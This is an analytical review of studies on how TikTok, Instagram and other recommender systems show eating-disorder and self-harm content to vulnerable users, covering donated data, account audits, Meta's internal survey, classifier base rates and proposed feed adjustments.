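Researchers can learn what a platform shows real users through data donations, in which users share the activity records the platform holds on them. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used a month of donated TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders, about three quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. The records covered 1.03 million videos, about 11,000 per person.

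The researchers modeled how likely TikTok was to deliver each of four kinds of video to the two groups. One kind, which they call toxic eating disorder videos, resembles the material from the pro-eating-disorder communities described earlier.

| Kind of video | Excess in patients' feeds | Relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | about 2.5 times |
| Dieting | +335% | about 4.4 times |
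| Exercise | +142% | about 2.4 times |
| Toxic eating disorder | +4,343% | about 44 times |

The largest multiple needs the most care, because a ratio can become very large when the control group sees almost none of something. In a later study by the same research group, pro-eating-disorder videos averaged 1.2% of patients' feeds. Dividing that by 44 gives roughly one such video in 3,700 for the controls. This is only a rough guide because the two studies identified videos differently, but it suggests that healthy users rarely saw these videos and that even patients' feeds were mostly other videos. Dieting videos have a much smaller multiple but are probably far more common, so they may account for more of the extra videos patients received.

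Patients were much more likely than controls to receive dieting videos but only slightly more likely to "like" them. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues take this as a sign that the feed responds to passive signals such as watch time. That seems right as far as likes go, since a slight difference in liking poorly explains a fourfold difference in delivery.

The evidence for the role of watch time is indirect because counts of videos delivered and liked don't measure how long anyone watched. Patients may also have searched for dieting videos or followed people who make them.

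If passive signals drive the feed, a patient who avoids liking harmful videos will gain little. The review suggests blocking creators, marking videos as "Not Interested" or resetting the feed, but notes that nobody has tested whether these steps work.

Patients and controls used TikTok about equally, so a difference in total use can't explain the gap. Patients whose feeds leaned further toward these videos also had more severe symptoms. The videos may have made people worse, or people who were more ill may have watched more of them. A month of records isn't enough to tell which.

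### Recovery and illness as one interest

Many people with eating disorders go to TikTok for help with recovery. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring themes in 250 TikTok posts, the first 25 they saw under each of ten recovery hashtags without logging in. Half contained something that reinforces eating disorders, such as weight comparisons or romanticized starvation. About 58% contained themes that clearly supported recovery, and many posts contained both. One researcher led the coding, which required a lot of interpretation, so another team might get somewhat different figures.

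The second part of the study used a month of donated records from 42 people with eating disorders. The earlier study also had 42 patients, a nearly equal share of whom had anorexia, so the two may include some of the same people. On average, TikTok delivered 5,871 videos to each person, including 139 recovery videos and 39 pro-eating-disorder videos.

People who received more of one kind also received more of the other. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both counts ranked the participants in the same order. Heavy users receive more of everything, but the correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos. The correlation between the two kinds' shares of each feed was 0.77. About a quarter of the identified videos carried both kinds of hashtag. The researchers excluded these from the main analysis, so double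 counting did not produce the result.

Averages don't show how widely feeds varied, even among patients. Pro-eating-disorder videos made up 0.3% or less of the feed for half the participants, but 20% for the participant with the highest share. Nobody received more than 157 of these videos, so that participant must have seen fewer than 800 videos in the month, far below the median of about 4,200. Ranking participants by number of harmful videos could easily have missed the one whose feed had the highest proportion.

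Collaborative filtering could explain the correlations. If the same people watch both recovery videos and pro-eating-disorder videos, the program places the two close together, whatever their makers intended. Griffiths and colleagues call this "algorithmic linkage". But the correlations are between people, so they would also appear if some participants were more preoccupied with food and looked for both kinds of video. The study did not examine which kind came first.

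Other research offers some evidence about the order in which users see recovery and harmful content. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of Pinterest in which the site recommended harmful posts after a user viewed recovery posts. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 young people in Britain who had experienced disordered eating. Some described watching one recovery video and then receiving a run of harmful ones. In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, 31 adults with current or past eating disorders similarly described looking for recovery content and ending up among weight-loss videos. People may misremember the order of videos, but an audit can record it.

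### Separating what users search for from what they watch

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, an audit from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested whether TikTok treats a request for help differently from an expression of distress. The researchers created 30 new accounts and ran them for the first week of January 2026. On the first day, they used half the accounts to search for phrases that expressed loneliness and low mood, and the other half to search for help or advice. They made no searches after that day.

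Within each half, the accounts behaved in one of three ways. Passive accounts watched every video for about seven seconds. Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for 25 seconds longer than that, and avoidant accounts watched all other videos for 25 seconds longer. No account liked or followed anything. The audit used five accounts for each of the six combinations and collected 8,727 videos.

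| Behavior | First search | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful, all videos | Potentially harmful, feed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% | 43% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% | 14% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% | 8% |

Watching affected the feeds far more than searching did. All the accounts began at similar levels. Levels then rose over several days in the engaged accounts' feeds and dropped sharply on the second day in the others. Because the accounts differed only in how they searched and watched, this is good evidence that 25 extra seconds per video is enough to fill nearly half a feed. The result supports the explanation Griffiths and colleagues proposed for their patients.

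It is less clear whether searching for help makes the feed safer, because the two measures of potentially harmful content are inconsistent. For engaged accounts, a search for help lowered the harmful share from 27% to 18% on one measure but left it unchanged at 43% on the other. The measures are supposed to differ only in whether they include videos from the first day's searches, but those were about 2 in every 42 videos, far too few to explain the gap between 18% and 43%.

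The labels are also unreliable. A language model classified the videos, and a person checked 100 of them. For potentially harmful videos, the model's F1 score was 64.5%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged videos that belong in the category, with recall, the share of videos in the category that the model flags. If the two were equal, the model would have missed about a third of the harmful videos, and about a third of the videos it flagged would have been harmless.

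This matters most for the finding that mental-health videos never fully disappear from the feeds of accounts that avoid them. In the check, the model caught every mental-health video, but 37% of the videos it flagged were about something else. Across the audit, it flagged about a quarter of all videos. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flags about 11% of unrelated videos, so an account that received no mental-health videos would still appear to have about 11%. The avoidant accounts had 11% to 13%. A check of 100 videos gives only a rough error rate, but most of the mental-health content that seemed to remain in those feeds could be classifier error. Errors of this size cannot explain the engaged accounts' 45%.

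The label "potentially harmful" is also broad. The largest categories were relentlessly cheerful advice that dismisses real distress and videos that encourage viewers to diagnose themselves. Suicide and self-harm videos were somewhat less common. So the 42% figure, even if correct, does not measure how much of the feed encouraged self-harm.

### Six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys

In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaigning organization, published a test of TikTok called *The Looks Trap*. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the center's researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. They used the accounts to pause on and like videos about appearance, fitness and building muscle. They collected 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

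According to the Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, one test account received harmful content about changing one's appearance within eight minutes, and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers made the accounts act like boys growing more anxious about their bodies, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations. According to Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026), TikTok maintains that it protects minors, and its rules prohibit this kind of material.

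The test is good evidence that TikTok will recommend such posts to an account registered to a 13-year-old, because one case is enough to show it. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens to real boys. The five and eight minutes come from single accounts, and the campaign page gives the 19-fold increase without a starting number, so it could mean a rise from 2 posts to 38 or from 50 to 950.

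The accounts' scrolling pace also matters. If each account scrolled for two hours, it saw about 1,100 posts, or one every six seconds, which is nearly as many as the average patient in the 2026 donation study watched in six days. A boy who watched more slowly would see far fewer posts in his first two hours, and probably some about football or games, which would give the program other interests to base its recommendations on.

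The increase after the simulated anxiety suggests that TikTok's recommendation algorithm links worry about one's body to self-harm. Establishing this would require comparing those accounts with others that kept scrolling for just as long without changing their behavior, because some of the increase could come from more time on the app.

### What donated data and audit accounts can establish

Donated data can show how often a platform sent a given kind of video to real people with a diagnosis, but not what those people would have received if they had watched differently. Volunteers may also differ from other patients. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no link between the number of pro-eating-disorder videos a person received and the severity of their symptoms, but with 42 volunteers it had only a 50% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3.

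Researchers can start two audit accounts with the same history, change one behavior in one of them, and attribute the difference in their feeds to that change. But they have to invent the behavior, and the results can depend heavily on what they choose. For example, audits that blindly follow recommendations tend to reach extreme content, while records of real users suggest that people mostly reach it by other routes, such as links from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, attributes this difference to most people having little interest in niche material and passing it over, which can teach the recommender to show less of it.

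That argument is reassuring about the average user but much less so about someone with an eating disorder, who may well keep watching. The donated records show that patients receive far more of these videos, and the UCLA audit shows that longer watching can produce this kind of difference from a nearly blank account. Researchers still need records of how long patients watch each video and whether their watching changes as their feeds change.

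Neither method shows that a feed causes illness. Test accounts cannot develop an eating disorder, and in donated records, illness may have come before the videos. Experiments on people come closer. One experiment, described by its co-author Hogg (2024), randomly divided 273 women aged 18 to 28 into two groups. Those who watched seven or eight minutes of TikTok videos about dieting, weight loss and exercise were less satisfied with their bodies immediately afterward. But the experiment excluded anyone ever diagnosed with an eating disorder, and it found a brief drop in satisfaction rather than an illness.

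Longer studies have not settled the question. The review by Griffiths and colleagues describes one that followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restricting food, and both disordered eating and this engagement increased over time. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but the analysis did not separate changes within each student from differences between students. Another study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image or the reverse, but it was too small to rule one out. It is similarly difficult to separate cause from effect in Meta's comparison of teenagers' survey answers with the posts Instagram showed them.

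A platform can randomly assign people to a less harmful feed, whereas assigning patients to a more harmful one would be unethical. Kalimeris and colleagues report that Facebook ran such a trial with videos containing borderline nudity, which its rules allowed. They selected users for whom these videos had made up an average of more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the videos' ranking scores by 0.1, and they left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of the videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. A similar trial with dieting videos could measure symptoms as well as likes, and would directly test whether changing the feed helps its users.

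## Instagram: an internal survey of teenagers and the posts they were shown

Meta, which owns Instagram, already holds the kind of viewing records that researchers studying TikTok had to request from volunteers. In the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers compared what teenagers saw on Instagram with how they said they felt. The company kept the study internal, but Reuters disclosed it in October 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the full report.

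### What Meta's researchers counted

Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. They counted a post as "eating disorder adjacent" if it prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. They also measured a wider set of sensitive posts, which Meta classes as mature themes, risky behavior, suffering, or harm and cruelty.

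| | Teenagers | Eating disorder adjacent | Wider sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often felt bad about their bodies | 223 | 10.5% | 27% |
| Others | 926 | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Ratio | | 3.2 | 2.0 |

If all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, about 4.7% of those posts were eating-disorder-adjacent, and the 223 teenagers, a fifth of the sample, received about 43% of these.

The threefold gap is far smaller than the 44-fold gap in the donated TikTok data, but the TikTok figure compared diagnosed patients with healthy people and counted only toxic eating disorder videos. Meta's category includes even an ordinary swimsuit photo, and its group consists of teenagers who gave a certain answer in a survey. So the 10.5% does not mean that a tenth of anyone's feed promoted eating disorders. Some of the material was still grim, including thin women in lingerie, fight videos and a drawing of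 a crying figure surrounded by despairing phrases, and the researchers put a content warning on their report for colleagues.

The result for the wider category is in some ways harder to explain. If the feed had only picked up on an interest in fitness, it is not obvious why it would also show more fights and suffering. Unhappy teenagers may linger on anything intense, or the 223 may have differed from the rest in age or some other way that affects the whole feed.

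### Did the feed find them, or did they find the posts?

Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings", and noted that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might be seeking the posts out. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said it supported the idea that "teens with psychological vulnerabilities are being profiled by Instagram", since much of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searching.

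Radesky's explanation is plausible because the feed wouldn't need to detect distress. A teenager who compares herself with a picture may look at it for longer, and the UCLA audit of TikTok found that longer watching alone can determine much of what a feed shows. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in New Mexico's case against Meta that the app had become "more sophisticated in using ranking to understand people's interests", according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. But the same teenager may also follow fitness models and search for diets, in which case the feed would be giving her what she asked for. Both can be true, since a search can start the process and the feed can continue it.

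A third possibility is that something else affects both which posts teenagers see and how they feel. For example, older girls might see more fashion posts than younger boys and also like their bodies less, whatever Instagram shows them.

Some of the gap could come from how the survey question sorted people, because Meta asked how teenagers felt *after using Instagram*. A girl who dislikes her body but sees few such posts might not blame the app, and would then be counted among the "others". A teenager with no earlier trouble who sees many such posts might be counted among the 223. The answers also do not show who was vulnerable to begin with.

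A small test offers some evidence that Instagram recommends this material. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, a campaign group and five young volunteers tested five new Teen Accounts, which have Meta's default protections, for two weeks in spring 2025. Instagram recommended body-image and disordered-eating content to four of them. New accounts have no long history of seeking such posts, which is evidence that seeking them out doesn't fully explain why teenagers see them. But five accounts can't show how common this is, or whether unhappy teenagers get more of it than others.

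Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the study proved the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He pointed to Meta's plan to match what minors see to PG-13 film standards, and said the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram since July 2025. Halving the overall rate could still leave the threefold gap. It is also unclear how much of the study's material Meta would class as age-restricted, since Instagram permitted it.

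The study's figures are somewhat old. Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) announced limits on sensitive content for teenagers in January, midway through the school year the survey covered.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Meta could recruit teenagers from both groups and randomly assign them to their usual feed or to one that ignores their past viewing. If personalization creates the gap between the groups' shares of body-focused posts, the gap should narrow in the second feed. If the teenagers' own choices create it, those who feel bad would keep searching for such posts and following the people who make them, so most of the gap would remain. A partial narrowing would suggest that both contribute.

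That experiment would explain where the posts come from. To learn whether they do harm, Meta would also need to survey everyone before and after. Turning off personalization changes much else about a feed, including how long people use it, so a third randomly chosen group should keep the usual ranking with only the body-focused posts pushed down, as Facebook did with borderline nudity. If that group felt better afterward than the group with the usual feed, the posts were part of the reason the usual-feed group felt worse.

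Part of what this requires now exists. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every US state over harm to young users. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists the terms, which include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, hidden like counts and the option of a feed that is not personalized. A federal judge signed the main agreement on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that the feed option was the first part of the settlement to take effect, in early December. Only teenagers in the United States can use it, according to Bell's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (2026).

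Comparing teenagers who opt out with those who don't would repeat the original problem, because the ones who opt out may be the most worried or have the most worried parents. Meta could avoid this by randomly choosing which teenagers see a prompt about the option. Suppose 20% of the prompted teenagers opt out and 2% of the others do. The two groups start out alike, so if the prompt's only effect is to persuade some teenagers to opt out, any later difference in the groups' survey answers comes from the extra 18% who did.

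If switching cut the share who often feel bad from 19% to 15%, the two groups as a whole would differ by only 0.7 percentage points, and Meta would need nearly 50,000 survey answers from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for a university but not for Instagram, which had about 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico alone in March 2024. The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to company data, although JURIST mentions no requirement to run experiments.

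Courts have not settled the causal question. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that the New Mexico judge found Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's teenage mental health crisis. His findings record a steep rise in disordered eating, including an 80% increase between 2011 and 2023 in the share of pupils in grades 6 to 8 who went without eating to control their weight. They also list many other influences on young people's mental health, from abuse to poorly funded schools. A statewide trend can't show how a particular kind of post affected the teenagers who saw it most. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, the judge chose not to take up stronger rules on recommendation algorithms.

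An 18-year-old from Mississippi, one of two plaintiffs in a jury trial that began in Los Angeles in late October 2026, blamed Instagram and Facebook for her disordered eating. Meta settled with her two days after jury selection started, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports, so the jury will not decide her claim against the company. The states also settled with Meta before a trial on the disputed facts, and Meta admits no wrongdoing in that settlement.

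### Screening for posts that break no rules

Meta's researchers found that the company's existing screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the sensitive posts that it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had designed the tools to catch posts that broke its rules, and these posts did not break them. The researchers called the result "not necessarily surprising", since the company had only recently begun to build an algorithm for this material.

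A purpose-built classifier would do better, but if the posts it is meant to detect are rare, most of its flags will still be wrong. Suppose that 0.1% of a million posts are harmful, and that the classifier catches 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Missed or correctly passed | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |

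Only about 7% of the flags are right. With *p* for the prevalence of harmful posts, *r* for the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* for the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, the general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half the flags to be right in this example, the classifier could wrongly flag only 0.08% of ordinary posts, a twelfth as many as before.

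Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Deleting all 10,790 would remove posts by thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Sending them to human moderators would work much better, since about one in 13 of the posts they reviewed would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000 without the flags. Ranking flagged posts lower in the feed does less harm per mistake than deletion, but fewer people would still see harmless posts, such as a swimming coach's.

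The main difficulty with the posts in Meta's study was deciding what to look for, because the classifier learns from people's judgments of posts that are often harmless individually. The 223 teenagers saw such posts more often than the others did, at 10.5% of the posts they were shown compared with 3.3%. At those rates, the same classifier's flags would be right about 90% and 73% of the time, respectively. The base-rate problem is more serious for the worst material, such as open encouragement of self-harm.

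Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (June 2026) describes a test that limits how many posts about subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety a teenager sees in one go. This is a sensible response to the study because a program can recognize a post about weightlifting without having to judge whether it is harmful. Meta gave no results from the test.

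The results Meta did publish are averages. Parents in four countries reviewed Facebook posts that the company had recommended to teenagers, and fewer than 2% struck most of the parents as inappropriate. Alice, a safety firm that Meta hired, found 68% less mature content on default Instagram Teen Accounts than on a competitor's version for teenagers. Neither figure compares teenagers who feel bad about their bodies with those who don't, and parents who judge posts one at a time can't see how often the same teenager is shown similar ones.

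### Changing the feed for people in distress

A platform could instead treat users differently according to how vulnerable they seem. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose a method called RankAid for people with suicidal thoughts. It leaves the existing recommender alone and adjusts its scores just before the user sees the results:

new score = max(0, *rel* − *α* × *v* × *ρ* + *β* × *v* × *τ*)

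Here *rel* is the recommender's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the user is to engage with an item. The user's vulnerability *v* runs from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). Each item has a risk *ρ* and a therapeutic value *τ*, also from 0 to 1. The settings *α* and *β* control how strongly the program penalizes risk and rewards therapeutic value.

Suppose a bleak film has an original score of 0.9, a risk of 0.8 and a therapeutic value of 0.2, while a gentle comedy has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7. With *α* and *β* both at 0.2, as in the main experiment, a stable user gets the bleak film first. At *v* = 1, the bleak film's score falls to 0.78 and the comedy's rises to 0.80, so the comedy comes first. The original scores still count for a lot, since the comedy overtakes the bleak film only when *v* is above about 0.91.

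Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. They told a language model to act as a psychologist and assign each film's risk and therapeutic value based on its title, genres and synopsis. They then raised *v* and recorded the top ten recommendations.

| Vulnerability | Harmful films | Therapeutic films | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
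| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

Accuracy here is a score that rises when films the user rated highly appear near the top of the list. It fell by about a third, which Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider acceptable for the sake of safety. That may be right for someone in a crisis, but the drop is large, and people who find their feed boring may look for the bleak material elsewhere.

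The researchers used the same labels to set the penalty and to measure the result, so the disappearance of harmful films shows only that the formula works as designed. Nobody in distress took part, and the researchers raised *v* by hand, with no effect on what the simulated users liked. There was also little echo chamber to break, because the language model labeled 18% of the films harmful and even the unadjusted recommender showed them at about half that rate. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed penalties failed, or even increased harm over time, once users' tastes changed in response to their feeds. Their own simulation kept tastes constant, so it doesn't show whether RankAid avoids this problem.

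Finding *v* is harder. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that another program will infer it, for instance from what people write, and they cite research on detecting suicidal thoughts in posts and search histories. To protect a few users this way, a platform would have to monitor everyone for signs of a mental health crisis. The base-rate problem would also return. If 1% of a million users were in crisis, and the program caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would correctly identify 8,000 people and mislabel 49,500.

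Most mislabeled teenagers would initially just see cheerful films for a few weeks. The record itself is more worrying, because a file listing which teenagers a company believes to be suicidal would interest advertisers, insurers and thieves. A parent or partner who noticed the feed suddenly becoming gentler might also guess the reason. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that the settlement leaves the "abusive underlying data practices" still to be dealt with. RankAid would add very sensitive information to that data. However, a feed that learns from every pause may already hold much of the same information in its embeddings, where it is harder for outsiders to steal or audit.

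Some protections don't require such a file. Limits on repetition can apply to every teenager, and a feed that isn't personalized doesn't need a vulnerability score. A platform could also let people set *v* themselves, with a switch for a gentler feed, though someone in crisis may be the least likely to look for it.

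## Film ratings and fan fiction: a test in which personalized recommendation reduced sensitive content

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, published by four Cornell University researchers in September 2025, reports that ordinary personalized recommenders showed people less sensitive material, on average, than they had chosen before. The researchers identified this material using warnings from film viewers and fan-fiction readers, whereas RankAid's designers let a language model decide which films were harmful. The result counts against the idea that collaborative filtering always amplifies troubling content, although some of the reduction may come from how the researchers measured it.

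### Adding warnings to ratings and likes

The film data combine MovieLens ratings with votes from Does the Dog Die?, a website where visitors report whether a film contains any of 137 things that some people want to avoid, from a pet's death to self-harm. The researchers counted a warning as present if at least 75% of voters agreed. The film data cover 32,604 films and 162,541 users. The fan fiction data cover 306,111 works on the site Archive of Our Own and 1.3 million readers who publicly liked them. An earlier project had sorted the site's tags into 36 kinds of warning.

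The researchers ran three recommenders on each dataset. The first picked at random from items the user had not seen. The second recommended the most popular items to everyone, which for films meant those with the highest average ratings. The third used collaborative filtering.

For each user and each warning, the researchers then calculated:

Amplification@*k* = (share of the user's top *k* recommendations with the warning) / (share of the user's history with the warning) − 1

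For films, "history" means the quarter of films that the user rated highest. For fan fiction, it means everything the user liked.

Suppose 10 of a user's 40 favorite films (25%) have a warning for blood. If 4 of the top 10 recommendations also have the warning, Amplification@10 is 40% / 25% − 1, or +60%. If 15 of the top 100 have it, Amplification@100 is −40%. The same list can therefore amplify blood at the top, where people look first, and reduce it overall. The researchers used the top 100 recommendations for 1,000 randomly chosen users in each dataset.

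Collaborative filtering had the lowest average amplification in both datasets, and it was below zero. The most-popular list amplified warnings most for films, and random selection amplified them most for fan fiction.

### What else could explain the reduction

The film recommender learned from ratings, which people give after thinking about what they watched. Films with a blood warning averaged 0.15 points lower on the five-point scale than films without one, and seven of the ten most common warnings were associated with lower ratings. A program that predicts ratings may therefore recommend such films less often. TikTok's feed learns largely from how long people watch, and people can watch all of a gruesome film that they then rate poorly.

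Missing labels may also make the recommendations look less sensitive than they are. Nobody had voted on 79% of the possible pairings of a film and a warning. If the amplification measure treats those films as free of the warning, as the dataset's published warning density does, it will understate the sensitive content from a recommender that favors little-known films. Random selection, which uses no information about users, also produced fewer film warnings than users' histories contained, so a reduction of this kind doesn't require personalization.

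For users with no flagged items in their history, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers added one imaginary flagged item. Suppose a user has 39 favorite films, none of which features an eating disorder. With the imaginary film added, the baseline is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the recommender then suggests two such films in its top 100, the formula gives −20%, a reduction, even though the user went from no such films to two. These are the users to check when asking whether a recommender spreads a rare pattern to new people. Only 249 of the films have a clear eating-disorder warning, so this probably affects most users for that warning.

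The recommenders also predicted users' preferences poorly. The researchers hid a tenth of each user's ratings or likes and checked how many hidden favorites each program could find. In its top 100, the film recommender found about one for every 45 users, compared with one for every 250 by random selection. The fan-fiction recommender found one for every 195 users, hardly better than random selection's one for every 206, while the most-popular list found one for every 15. The fan-fiction accuracy test used only a tenth of the works, so the full version may have done better. Still, recommenders this inaccurate provide little evidence about the effects of a feed that predicts preferences well.

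Averages could hide a small group here, as they do in a platform's prevalence report. If half a percent of users belonged to a vulnerable group, a sample of 1,000 would include about five of them. If amplification were +300% for those five and −20% for everyone else, the average would still be about −18%.

This data may not contain such a group. A self-harm warning can apply to a teenage drama, a thriller and a war film, which have different audiences. Members of a pro-eating-disorder community return to the same posts, but people who have watched films with the same warning may have nothing else in common. A film about self-harm is also not necessarily harmful. The Cornell researchers oppose banning such material and want people to be able to avoid it if they choose.

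They also trained each recommender only once, so there was no feedback loop. In simulations in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), each user's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested, even though users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied habits when compared at the end of the simulation. A single round can miss that trend, although narrower habits could mean more sensitive content or less, depending on what the user started with.

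In a later paper, *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same website's warnings to test how often language models suggest films with content that a particular user wants to avoid. They took film requests from Reddit, assigned each user a sensitivity, such as to gore or self-harm, and counted how many of a model's top five suggestions violated it. The violation rate was 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 35% for its later GPT-5.2. A small open model with extra training had a rate of about 1%. Its top ten suggestions included 11% of the films that Reddit users had recommended, compared with 14% for GPT-5.2.

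These are conditional rates with no comparison to random or popular films, so they don't measure amplification. The labels are also imperfect. When people checked 50 test cases, the films kept as correct answers respected the user's sensitivity in only 74% of them. But the results show that a low average wouldn't help someone who has asked to avoid a subject and still gets it in a third of their suggestions.

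### The same feed against four baselines

Suppose that 6% of the posts in a user's feed promote extreme dieting. Whether the feed amplifies these posts depends on the comparison.

| Baseline | Dieting posts in the baseline | Amplification minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's history | 8% | −25% |
| A list of the most popular posts | 1.5% | +300% |
| A chronological feed from followed accounts | 4% | +50% |
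| What the user would have chosen alone | 10% | −40% |

The history baseline, which the Cornell researchers used, includes the effects of earlier recommendations. If the feed raised a user's share of sensitive content from 1% to 8% last year and then kept it there, amplification measured against history would be zero. The popularity baseline can overstate amplification, because any feed personalized to a minority taste, such as jazz, will appear to amplify it.

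A chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, is not neutral either. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that news outlets were much more dominant in Twitter users' chronological feeds than in their ranked ones, and that the chronological feeds were more vulnerable to spam. If a diet company posts every ten minutes, switching to a ranked feed may reduce dieting posts even if the ranking program has learned nothing about diets.

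Comparing a feed with what the user would have chosen without the recommender comes closest to measuring what the recommender caused, but nobody can observe those choices directly. The comparison is also a poor guide to safety, because a feed with 6% dieting posts may be dangerous for a person recovering from an eating disorder even if they would have chosen more such posts alone.

### Keeping some users on a chronological feed

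A randomized holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a platform withholds a feature. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed as a randomized holdout. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) studied this group, which by then included nearly two million daily active accounts, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They compared the share of each group that saw tweets from a given set of politicians between April and August 2020. A ratio of 0% means that the two feeds reached equal shares of users, and 100% means that the ranked feed reached twice the share.

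Ranking increased the reach of every major party studied in seven countries. In Canada, the increase was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, which doesn't support the common view that ranking favors extremes.

Users were assigned at random, but those in the holdout still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had found and shared, so the holdout doesn't fully represent Twitter without ranking. Huszár and colleagues expect this exposure to make their estimates too low. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranking they tested had changed over the years.

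Reach can also understate the amplification of rare harmful patterns, because it counts each person once, however many posts they see. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 users see self-harm posts whichever feed they get, but they see two each on the chronological feed and 50 each on the ranked one. Reach would be amplified by 0%. A holdout could reveal this concentration only if researchers counted views per person.

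Later experiments suggest that ranking can also change the chronological feed used as a baseline. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterward, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The exact size of this difference is uncertain because only a minority of participants recorded their feeds for the researchers.

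Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on whom they followed or on their political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep the accounts they found through ranking. They also note that people who originally chose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey missed. If the first explanation is right, studies that turn ranking off will tend to understate its earlier effects. Twitter's holdout avoids much of this problem because its members had never used the ranked feed. Teenagers who turn off personalization on Instagram may likewise keep seeing accounts they followed because of the old feed.

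Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used 1,120 audit accounts to compare X's ranked and chronological feeds in November 2024. A language model ran each account as one of 14 invented personalities. The ranked feed had more toxic and polarizing posts than the chronological one. This doesn't contradict the finding about extreme parties on Twitter, since a politician from a mainstream party can write a toxic post, and the company changed its owner and algorithm between the two studies.

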